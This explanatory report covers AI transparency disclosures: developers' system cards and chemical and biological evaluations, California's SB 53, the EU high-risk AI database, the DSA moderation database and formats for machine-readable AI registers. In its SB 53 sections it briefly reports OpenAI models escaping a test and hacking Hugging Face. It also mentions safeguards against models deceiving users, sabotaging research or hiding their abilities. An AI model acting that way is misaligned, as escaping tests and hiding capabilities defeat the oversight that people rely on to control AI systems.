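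A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), then applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because the companies were already among the most open. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, but no report met the other seven. No developer gave a sample question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google five of 19.

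The missing details can change what a score means. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer, and reported that both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that the newer model was no better at such work. But when the test's developer, SecureBio, required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but could have warned readers that the easier version might hide a difference.

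Google's report showed Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring somewhat higher than earlier Gemini models on six tests, but it included no human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which makes the model look better by comparison. A biosecurity official reading only Google's report would see steady progress but would not learn that the model performed at about the level of experts.

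For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning, which pose different dangers. Developers have good reasons to keep such questions private, but Reed and colleagues point out that one redacted example would reveal little.

The study covers only one kind of test, and the cards have changed since, but models are still difficult to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released within about a week of each other. They found that the companies often ran different tests, and that even on the same test they might use different versions, tools or settings. Some of the most important claims, such as OpenAI's description of Astra as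 its "most aligned model", do not come from a shared test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) addresses the problem from outside the companies by collecting 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models in one place and adding signals about how sound each result is.

Late publication makes these reports less useful, because customers need them before adopting a model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, but the report that Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models.

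### What California now requires

A developer can now break the law by publishing a report late. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

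The public sees only part of the information that developers disclose under SB 53. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, developers privately send government agencies their reports of major incidents and their summaries of the risks of using models internally.

The first prominent complaint came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, *Fortune*). OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that under the framework this rating required special safeguards against a model deceiving its users, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities,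 and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It had no definitive test of such independence, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of long independent tasks. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

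The published documents let the Midas Project compare the system card with the framework and point out a safeguard that seemed to be missing, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in public. But outsiders could not settle the dispute, because it depended on unpublished judgements about what the model could do. OpenAI's leaders may also be able to override the advisory group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, recommends that OpenAI remove that power.

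ARI had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly describes the law as requiring "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, view the law more favourably, as a way to produce evidence for later rules, with companies designing their own safety practices and government bodies checking the results. They accept that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and needs more capacity to evaluate models.

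There is little sign so far that legal requirements have changed what the cards contain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state laws up to June 2026, found that the bills that passed were modest and matched existing industry practice. Anthropic had itself proposed requiring developers to publish system cards at release. Its 2026 cards refer to the new compliance framework, but the Claude 4.5 card of 2025 already covered agents, hacking, misalignment and the Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers that published the least have more to change, but the main studies cannot show whether they have done so, because Wan and colleagues and Reed and colleagues both assessed documents from before the law took effect.

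The limits of California's SB 53 became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The law did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, called the narrower scope a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

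New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that already publishes a detailed system card for California may therefore have little to add for New York.

### Findings that no law asks for

The best system cards contain results that a marketing department would leave out, though critics sometimes treat the cards as marketing. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that its new model refused malicious requests least often among the models it tested as agents, and that it did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Neither result is likely to amount to a catastrophic risk under California's definition, so Anthropic could probably have left both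 out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests. A reader who compares successive cards can see the company becoming less confident in its models, which a single card would not reveal.

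Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish fewer risk results than capability results because reporting a risk could expose them to lawsuits, whereas a high capability score helps to sell the product. An unflattering result is therefore more credible than a flattering one, since the developer gains nothing obvious by inventing it. But the developer still chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so a reader can't infer that a risk missing from the card is small.

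Developers also differ in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic's transparency and OpenAI's external testing, but nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published no risk tests when they released their models. A customer comparing a detailed card with a sparse one may wrongly conclude that the more open developer has the more dangerous model.

Some important findings appear outside system cards. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that described new alignment concerns and an unreleased system it called Model 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Developers normally write a system card when they release a model, so a customer who read only the cards would not have known about Model 2.

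## What will the EU database of high-risk AI systems contain?

The EU database will name the supplier of each high-risk AI system and describe the system's purpose, but it will have no field for how often the system makes mistakes. It is not open yet. The AI Act requires the European Commission to set it up for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and assessing benefit claims. Each entry will cover one product with a stated purpose, whereas a system card covers a model that people may use for almost anything. An entry should therefore be more useful to someone affected by a decision, provided it contains what they need.

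### Who has to register

According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, the official online text of the provision, three groups have to register.

- *Providers of high-risk systems*, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop a system and offer it under their own name, must register themselves and the system before it goes on the market.
- *Providers of exempt systems* must do the same when they have concluded that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk after all.
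- *Public authorities*, including EU institutions and anyone acting on their behalf, must register their use of a high-risk system before they start using it.

A private company that uses someone else's system does not have to register. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, only entitles these companies to register voluntarily. If a supermarket chain ranks applicants with a program it bought, the program should be in the database, but the supermarket probably won't be, so an applicant couldn't learn there whether the chain uses such a program. New York City's bias-audit law puts the duty to publish on the employer instead of the supplier.

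Other systems are left out of the EU database. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, go into national databases instead. According to the European Commission's FAQ for the database, high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, needs an entry only if it also falls under Annex III. Yet the Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" on the home page of its *High-Risk AI Systems Database*.

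### What an entry can answer

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields, of which the provider of a high-risk system completes up to 13. These cover contact details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a "basic and concise description" of its data and logic, its status, and the countries where it is available. The provider also uploads the instructions for use, a declaration that the system complies with the Act, and the system's certificate if an outside body has issued one.

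A public authority completes five fields: its own contact details, the contact details of the person filing, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of a fundamental rights assessment, and a summary of a data protection assessment.

Suppose a city council refuses someone a welfare benefit after software has assessed the claim. The table shows how far the entries would help.

| The claimant's question | What the entries offer |
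|---|---|
| Does the council use a high-risk system? | Yes, if the council has registered its use |
| Who supplies it? | The provider's name and contact details |
| What is it for? | A description of the intended purpose |
| What information does it use? | A short general description |
| Did anyone consider its effect on claimants' rights? | A summary of the council's assessment |
| How often is it wrong? | No field |
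| Does it make more mistakes with some groups? | No field |
| How much did it count in this case? | No field |
| How can the claimant contest the decision? | No field |

The database has no field for error rates, but some may reach it through the instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act requires these instructions to state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A welfare adviser could look for the figures there, though the instructions are written for the council's staff. A researcher comparing every benefits system in the EU would have to open each set of instructions, and could compare the figures only if the suppliers had measured the same thing.

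The summary of the fundamental rights assessment may be the most useful field for the claimant, but Annex VIII does not specify what the summary must cover. The AI Office must produce a questionnaire for the assessments, which could make the summaries more alike.

### A weak duty to make the data machine-readable

Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the information "shall be accessible and publicly available in a user-friendly manner", but it "should be easily navigable and machine-readable". In EU legislation, "shall" expresses an obligation, while "should" normally appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. Anyone trying to force the Commission to offer a bulk download would therefore have a fairly weak case. The preamble repeats the aim of machine-readable data and suggests a keyword search for the public.

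The fields will also limit what software can do. Few besides the system's status and the list of countries have an obvious set of fixed answers. The purpose and the data description are free text, the instructions are a whole document, and Annex VIII calls for a "scanned copy" of the certificate.

The Commission sets the database's technical specifications after consulting experts, so it could still add standard categories and good search tools. Adding a new field, such as one for error rates, would probably need new legislation. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, lists the articles under which the Commission may supplement or amend the Act by itself, and neither Article 49 nor Article 71 is among them.

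### The closed section

Providers and public authorities register AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section of the database. Only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read this section, and its entries are shorter than those in the public section.

| Who files | Fields in a public entry | Fields in a closed entry | What the closed entry omits |
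|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | 13 | 7 | Data and logic, certificate details and copy, declaration of conformity, instructions, web link |
| Provider of an exempt system | 7 | 6 | The legal condition for the exemption |
| Public authority | 5 | 3 | Both assessment summaries |

*Annex II*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the fields in the original annex that do not apply to these systems. A regulator looking up a border agency's risk-scoring tool would learn its name, supplier and purpose. The regulator would have to ask for the documents to learn what data the tool uses or what the agency's rights assessment found. A traveller whom officers keep stopping could not see the entry.

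Police forces can reasonably argue for keeping some details from the public, since people who know what a tool looks for may be able to avoid it. The argument is weaker for withholding those details from regulators, the only readers of the closed section, although a shorter entry would reveal less if the database leaked. Amsterdam and Helsinki left policing systems off their registers, whereas the law will keep them out of public view in the EU database.

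### The dispute over exempt systems

A system in a high-risk area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or refines work that a person has already done. A company might decide that its recruitment software only sorts applications into folders, while an applicant might think the sorting affects who gets an interview. Registration gives outsiders a list of the systems that providers have judged exempt.

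In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempt systems, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It described the change as "reducing the registration burden". Industry welcomed the proposal, but civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole, according to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU's data protection authorities also objected, in a joint opinion on the package in January 2026.

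The European Parliament and the member states restored the duty in a provisional deal in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The law firm Travers Smith noted in *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* that providers would have to supply less information than before. The final regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, deletes two of the nine fields for exempt systems.

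The two deleted fields, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the original *Annex VIII*, were a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and a list of the EU countries where the system is available. Providers still have to state which legal condition they rely on, so a reader will be able to learn that a supplier considers its recruitment software a narrow procedural tool, but not why. A trade union in Portugal will not be able to tell from the entry whether the software is on sale there.

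The legislators' reasons appear in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the regulation's preamble. They considered registration crucial for public accountability but wanted more proportionate requirements, because exempt systems pose no significant risk. They also pointed out that providers must still document their assessment and that national authorities can request it. The first reason assumes that the provider has judged its system correctly, and a summary of the grounds would have helped outsiders find the cases where it had not. Dropping the summary also saves little work, since the provider must write the assessment anyway.

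An EU entry for an exempt system will give a journalist only a name, a purpose and a legal category. Unlike California's explanations for withdrawn systems, it will not include reasons that the journalist could dispute. This is still better than the Commission's original proposal, which would have given the public no list of exempt systems.

The amendment also left a mistake in the text. Article 49 still requires closed entries for exempt systems to include the countries field, which no longer exists.

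### When the database will open

The amending regulation postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 2028 date hardly affects the database, because Article 49 covers only the Annex III uses.

The legal position on registration is less clear. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49, which requires registration, is in Section 5. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore records that the registration duty "formally remains applicable" from that day. Henning (2026) noted the same gap in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed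 back to mid-to-late 2027*, a report for Euractiv, and wrote that companies might still have to register by August.

However, there is a good argument that providers have nothing to register yet. Section 1 contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and which are exempt. If those rules do not apply until December 2027, no system can yet be high-risk under them. In practice, providers also have nowhere to register. Henning reported that the Commission would set up the database only in the second half of 2027. For now there is only a prototype website labelled "POC", for proof of concept, although its home page calls it the official database.

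Even after it opens, the database will omit many systems already in use. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A supplier could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

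A missing entry will be as hard to interpret as a missing bias audit in New York, because the supplier may have broken the law or may have launched the product before the registration requirement applied.

### A precedent: the database of moderation decisions

The Commission already runs a much larger mandatory database under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a "statement of reasons". According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must cover the restriction, the facts and the legal or contractual ground for it, any use of automation and the user's options for redress. Platforms also file these statements, without personal data, in the DSA Transparency Database. An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), describes the database as open, standardised and centralised.

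The platforms file a couple of billion statements a month, and the full archive takes up about four terabytes, according to Maynard, a developer who has worked with the data. Researchers can study the files in bulk because they have labelled fields that software can process. For example, *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million statements from eight large platforms to study automated moderation and the countries in which restrictions applied.

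Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, tested the database against its three legal aims of transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content. They reviewed its fields, its guidelines for platforms and the ways researchers can get the data. They then ran statistical analyses on 3.52 billion statements that major social media platforms had submitted over 20 months, to see whether the data could show how severe the restrictions were, which content the platforms classed as illegal and how quickly the platforms acted.

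Groesch and colleagues concluded that the database falls short of its aims, and they attributed much of the failure to its design. It is hard to use and lacks key data for scrutinising decisions or monitoring illegal content, so some of its aims could not be met however the statements were analysed. They also doubted whether the platforms' reports were consistent, reliable and valid, so they treated their statistical results as a test of the database rather than as findings about moderation. They proposed improvements and argued that the EU should also reconsider the database's aims.

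*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) points out that the statements contain only metadata and do not link to particular posts. A researcher can learn that a platform removed a video as hate speech but cannot watch the video and judge whether the platform was right.

Their review of earlier research also found that platforms mostly cite their own terms of service, often without naming the rule. If a platform removes a criminal threat for breaking its terms, the statement may not record it as illegal content, which makes the database a poor guide to how much illegal content there is. ITIF, a US technology think tank, adds in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) that the data lack important information on the types of content platforms restricted and whether the restrictions applied outside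 the EU.

*Automated Transparency* (2024) found some gains in transparency, but it also found that the database's structure gave platforms considerable freedom over what to report. Trujillo and colleagues report that platforms made little use of the optional fields. X, Facebook and Instagram described heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports, but their statements in the database did not show the same decisions as fully automated.

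The Commission introduced common templates for the periodic reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo and colleagues then checked the data from the eight largest social media platforms, which filed 630 million statements in the second half of that year. They found that the new formats made large-scale automated checks possible for the first time, but that all eight platforms' data still had faults.

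The filing delays were the easiest to measure. The European Commission's site for the *DSA Transparency Database* advertises tracking in "almost real-time", and the law requires platforms to file "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed practically on the day of each decision, and YouTube usually took a day. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, then gradually worked through the backlog. Its median delay was 30.9 days.

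The new templates did not settle definitions either. In its periodic report, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after Trujillo and colleagues added businesses and tourists to the population, YouTube's figure was 1.65 times the total. Google, which owns YouTube, complained that the Commission had not explained precisely how to count users.

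### Where the comparison is weak

A statement of reasons describes one decision, whereas an entry in the AI database will describe a product or a public body's use of it. The AI database will be much smaller, and people will be able to read individual entries without special tools. The largest platforms send millions of statements, while an AI supplier will fill in an online form once for each system, so X's backlog is poor evidence of how promptly AI suppliers will file.

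The AI entries may be harder to check. Researchers found some of the platforms' inconsistencies by comparing the database with the companies' periodic reports, but AI suppliers will not have to publish a second set of figures about the same systems.

The findings on design apply more directly. Groesch and colleagues needed only the list of fields to see what information was missing, and anyone can do the same with Annex VIII. Both databases lack the evidence an outsider needs to judge whether a decision was right. The platforms' database at least has a field for the legal or contractual ground of each decision, while entries in the AI database will not cover individual decisions.

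Article 86 is the AI Act's closest equivalent to a statement of reasons. It gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The claimant who lost the welfare benefit could use it to ask the council for some of the information the database will lack. But only the claimant would receive the answer, so a journalist looking for a pattern across thousands of refusals would have to collect the explanations one at a time.

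## What makes disclosures machine-readable and comparable?

A journalist who collects thousands of explanations, register entries or model cards has to count and compare them. Software can do most of the counting if the disclosures are machine-readable. A filer can make its own disclosures machine-readable by publishing a tidy spreadsheet, but making them comparable is harder because that also depends on what other filers do.

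### Six requirements

To find out how many governments use AI to look for fraud in benefit claims, and how often those systems are wrong, a researcher would need registers that meet six requirements. Existing disclosures fall short on all of them.

A researcher first needs every entry, either as a file or through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. When Das and Guha searched for national registers of government AI in June and July 2026, they found 17 but could not use three of them as datasets. Australia's library of AI uses requires a special membership. The Chinese and Indian sites let visitors look up entries, but Das and Guha found no official release of the underlying data. For several other countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Norway, they had to build their own tables from web pages and feeds.

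Each system also needs a permanent identifier, so that the researcher does not count it twice or lose it when its name changes. Names are unreliable identifiers. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, tried to link AI models on Hugging Face to their training data. They collected 12,514 different dataset names, many of them incomplete, from the models' records and could match 10,193 to a dataset on the site. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), the dataset that appears most often in these records is "imagefolder", a generic label for a folder of images, so two models that list it may have been trained on entirely different data.

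Filers must also understand each field in the same way. In *CroissantMiner*, a study of dataset documentation (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked 30 fields for each of 102 datasets, with at least three people judging every answer. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The field for whether a dataset is "live" scored 0.96, but the field for its publisher scored −0.09, worse than chance. Annotators disagreed over whether the publisher was the website hosting the data, the venue of the research paper or the authors' institution. Arda and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the field's ambiguous definition rather than to the annotators.

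Some disclosures have no published definitions, as Peljto and colleagues note of Norway's overview of public-sector AI. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in model documentation, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

To compare categories, researchers need a fixed list of values. A fraud detector might appear under social protection in one register, finance in another and law enforcement in a third. Das and Guha had to abandon comparisons of function, technology and level of government because each source used its own vocabulary. The options on the list also have to be distinct. The UK register's list of project phases includes "Beta/Pilot", "Private Beta" and "Public Beta", so two departments could file similar trials under different phases.

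Reported numbers need units and test conditions to be comparable. Suppose an agency's system examines 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 300 claims and is right about 150 of them, so it flags 150 honest claimants and misses 50 frauds. The agency could truthfully report an error rate of 2% (200 mistakes in 10,000 claims), 25% (the share of frauds it missed) or 50% (the share of flagged claimants who were honest). A field labelled "error rate" would accept all three. Results in system cards are also hard to compare because developers run the same test with different tools or settings.

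Finally, the researcher needs a version history to tell whether a system changed or only its description did. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update documentation after a major change to a model, and that version records are inconsistent or missing. The conflicting growth rates for the US inventory arose because news reports used different copies of the 2024 list. Lorenz's proposal for a German register would avoid this problem by time-stamping and keeping every version of the data.

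### Valid files with little in them

A file can follow a format perfectly and still contain almost nothing worth comparing. The evidence for this comes from AI bills of materials, which extend software bills of materials (machine-readable lists of a program's components) to include models, datasets and their licences.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Software could open every file, and every file contained all the fields the format requires. But the average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no file scored above 69.

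| Field | Share of files that contain it |
|---|---|
| Fields the format requires | 100% |
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% (211 files) |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 files) |
| Energy quantity or unit | 0% |

The description field was filled in for nearly every model, but almost always with placeholder text, so a program that counted filled fields would wrongly count those models as described. None of the 19 files with an energy entry gave a quantity or a unit.

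Some of the zeros probably come from the tool missing information that developers did disclose. The tool found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 files, yet more than half of the model cards that Mamirov and colleagues read covered unsuitable uses, a closely related subject. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. A converter can easily miss free text on a model card that a person would have no trouble finding.

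Even a valid answer from a fixed list can mislead. Jewitt and colleagues checked datasets and models labelled with one of three common open licences, which allow reuse as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. About 96% of both the datasets and the models lacked the licence text. A company could filter for these labels and still need legal advice on whether it may use the results.

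### Comparing the world's registers

Earlier researchers had mostly studied government registers one at a time. Das and Guha combined the 14 usable national sources with two multi-country collections. One is Public Sector Tech Watch, which covers Europe, and the other contains records from the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Together, these sources hold 8,368 records on 72 countries, though some systems appear more than once.

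Every source had its own columns, so Das and Guha mapped them onto 23 shared fields. This took some judgement. For example, they treated "human review required", "human intervention" and "human involved in the final decision" as one field, although a rule requiring review does not prove that a review takes place.

| Field | Sources that include it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| System name | 16 |
| Responsible organisation | 16 |
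| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Stage, such as pilot or in operation | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, US) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| Appeal process | 1 (US) |

The researcher looking for fraud detectors could therefore find out who runs a system from almost any of the 16 sources, but only one has a field for how a claimant can appeal.

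Das and Guha measured how alike two schemas are using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fields in both schemas divided by the number in at least one. For example, register A might have fields for name, organisation, description, stage and technology, while register B has the first four of these plus risks, legal basis and a contact. They share four of eight distinct fields, so their similarity is 0.5.

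That is close to the actual average similarity of 0.53 across 120 pairs of registers. Chile's and Colombia's were the most alike, at 0.85, and the least similar pair scored 0.21. Registers introduced within two years of each other were barely more similar than the rest (0.540 against 0.504), a difference that chance could explain. The registers did not form clear groups by geography either, so there is little sign that governments are settling on a common form on their own.

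The measure can understate or overstate how comparable two registers are. The US schema has 21 of the 23 fields and Argentina's has five. The two must share all five, since sharing only four would give a score of 0.18, lower than any pair in the study. Their similarity is still only 5 ÷ 21, or 0.24, even though a researcher could find every Argentine field in the US data. A high score can also mislead, because filers in two registers with the same fields may define those fields differently.

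The study also separates structural omission, where a register has no field for the information, from reporting omission, where filers leave an existing field blank. Its 16 sources and 23 fields make 368 possible combinations, and Das and Guha could measure completion for 187 of them. Roughly half of the possible information was therefore missing because no field existed for it. Where there was a field, filers often completed it. Of the 187, 115 were complete in every record and only 24 were complete in fewer than half. Most registers have no field for appeals, and US agencies seldom fill in theirs.

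### More fields or fuller fields?

Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore filled in every field in their inventories, while the US had the lowest average completion, at 54.9%. The US ranks much higher by the amount of information, because its records have 21 fields and an average of 11 or 12 are filled in, more than twice Argentina's five.

That average does not show which fields are empty. If every agency completed ten fields and one agency in seven completed the other 11, the average would be about 55%, the same as if agencies completed every field a little over half the time. But a reader who needed one of the 11 neglected fields would be much less likely to find it in the first case. The average also gives a system's name the same weight as its appeal process, and a field marked "in-progress" the same weight as a finished assessment.

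Some blanks are legitimate, such as the testing and appeals fields for tools that US agencies have not yet deployed. A government can also raise its completion rate by deleting the fields that agencies find hardest to fill in, which would leave the public knowing less. Das and Guha make the general point that counting fields makes long, half-empty forms look better than they are, while completion rates do the same for short forms. A fairer measure takes one field at a time and counts only the entries that should have an answer.

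### Two lists of the same country

Das and Guha could check eight cases in which a national register and an international collection covered the same country. Software suggested 490 possible matches, and they accepted 81 after checking them by hand.

| Country | National register | International collection | Matched records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | Tech Watch, 65 | 48 |
| France | 120 | Tech Watch, 80 | 17 |
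| Netherlands | 1,507 | Tech Watch, 168 | 9 |
| UK | 133 | Tech Watch, 135 | 6 |
| US | 3,611 | Policy Innovation Lab/USAID, 10 | 1 |
| Mexico | 119 | Policy Innovation Lab/USAID, 4 | 0 |
| UK | 133 | Policy Innovation Lab/USAID, 3 | 0 |
| Uruguay | 28 | Policy Innovation Lab/USAID, 2 | 0 |

The last four rows are weak evidence because the international collection had so few records. The British and Dutch figures are more striking. Two lists of the UK's public-sector AI are about the same length but have only six confirmed systems in common.

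The true overlap is probably higher, because Das and Guha rejected doubtful matches, and differences in language, naming or update dates could have hidden others. Without shared identifiers, nobody can say how much higher. Das and Guha recommend treating the sources as complementary, since each may contain systems the other lacks, but a researcher who added the lists together would count some systems twice.

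Totals are just as hard to compare. The US inventory has more than twice as many entries as the Dutch register, but US agencies marked only 1,040 of theirs as deployed, while about 1,370 of the Dutch entries (91%) are for systems in operation. The Dutch register also includes municipalities, while the US inventory covers only federal agencies. Singapore's source is instead a portfolio of technologies on offer, almost half of them from one university.

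### Existing formats

Several formats already meet some of the six requirements, and they describe different things.

| Format | What a record describes | What it can express | How widely it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face metadata | A model | Task, licence, parent model, datasets, related papers | Covers millions of models, with many fields empty |
| Croissant | A dataset | Files and their structure, origin, permitted uses, collection and labelling | More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone |
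| AI Cards | One use of an AI system | Purpose, components, personal data, human control, risks, certificates | One worked example at its launch in 2024 |
| AI bill of materials | A model or system and its parts | Suppliers, versions, licences, datasets, links | Limited |

Hugging Face holds a metadata record for each model, which anyone can download through its API. Labelled tags make the record easy to process. For example, a tag beginning "license:" gives the licence, and another type links a model to the one it was adapted from. But much of the content has to come from developers, who often leave it out. Jewitt and colleagues examined 152,246 models and could connect 39,942 of them, about a quarter, to a named dataset, even counting datasets inherited from a parent model.

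Croissant has spread further than any other format designed for AI documentation. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) describes how the format builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already use to index web pages. The format has four layers, which cover general details (such as name and licence), the files, how the data are organised, and what the data mean for machine learning. An extension covers responsible AI, including how people collected and labelled the data. In 2024 three large repositories described over 400,000 datasets in Croissant. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the format, put the total at 700,000 in February 2026, and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, counts more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone.

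Version 1.1, released in February 2026, can also record where each file came from and who processed it. Its standard codes for permitted uses, such as "non-commercial use", let software check whether a planned use is allowed. Common Crawl has adopted it. This could eventually help the newspaper publisher trace a page to a particular release of the archive, but only if AI developers named the release they used.

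Croissant's numbers owe a lot to automation. Repositories can generate the technical layers from the files themselves, but no program can work out from a folder of photographs whether the people in them consented. That information has to come from the dataset's creators, who often never wrote it down. In 602 papers describing datasets, Arda and colleagues found answers for an average of 19 of Croissant's 30 fields. In the 102 papers that people checked, 12% of the core fields had no answer, compared with 36% of the responsible-AI fields. Fewer than a quarter of all 602 papers gave the data collection period.

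The NeurIPS conference has used its power over publication to get more of these fields filled. NeurIPS (2025) made Croissant metadata compulsory for papers in its datasets track, which allowed automatic checks on submissions. In 2026 it also required the responsible-AI fields. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of the 2025 track's authors reported difficulties with submission, mainly with hosting the data and generating the metadata. AI models can draft the answers, and reviewers judged 83% of one model's drafts fully correct. Models do worst on the long answers about responsible AI, where the information is scattered through a paper.

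*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents a format designed for regulation and based on the EU AI Act's requirements for technical documentation. Each card has a version number, an issue date, a one-page visual summary in nine sections, and a linked file that software can read. It usefully records human control through fixed options for whether a person can opt out of the system's output, challenge it, correct it or have it reversed. A benefit claimant could use these answers, and a researcher could compare them across thousands of systems.

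The evidence that people can use the cards is thin. The paper has one example, an illustrative tool for monitoring students during online exams. In a survey of 23 master's students after a presentation of the format, all saw some value in it for developers and authorities, but four saw none for communicating with the public. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote before the Act's final text came out and left adoption to be assessed later.

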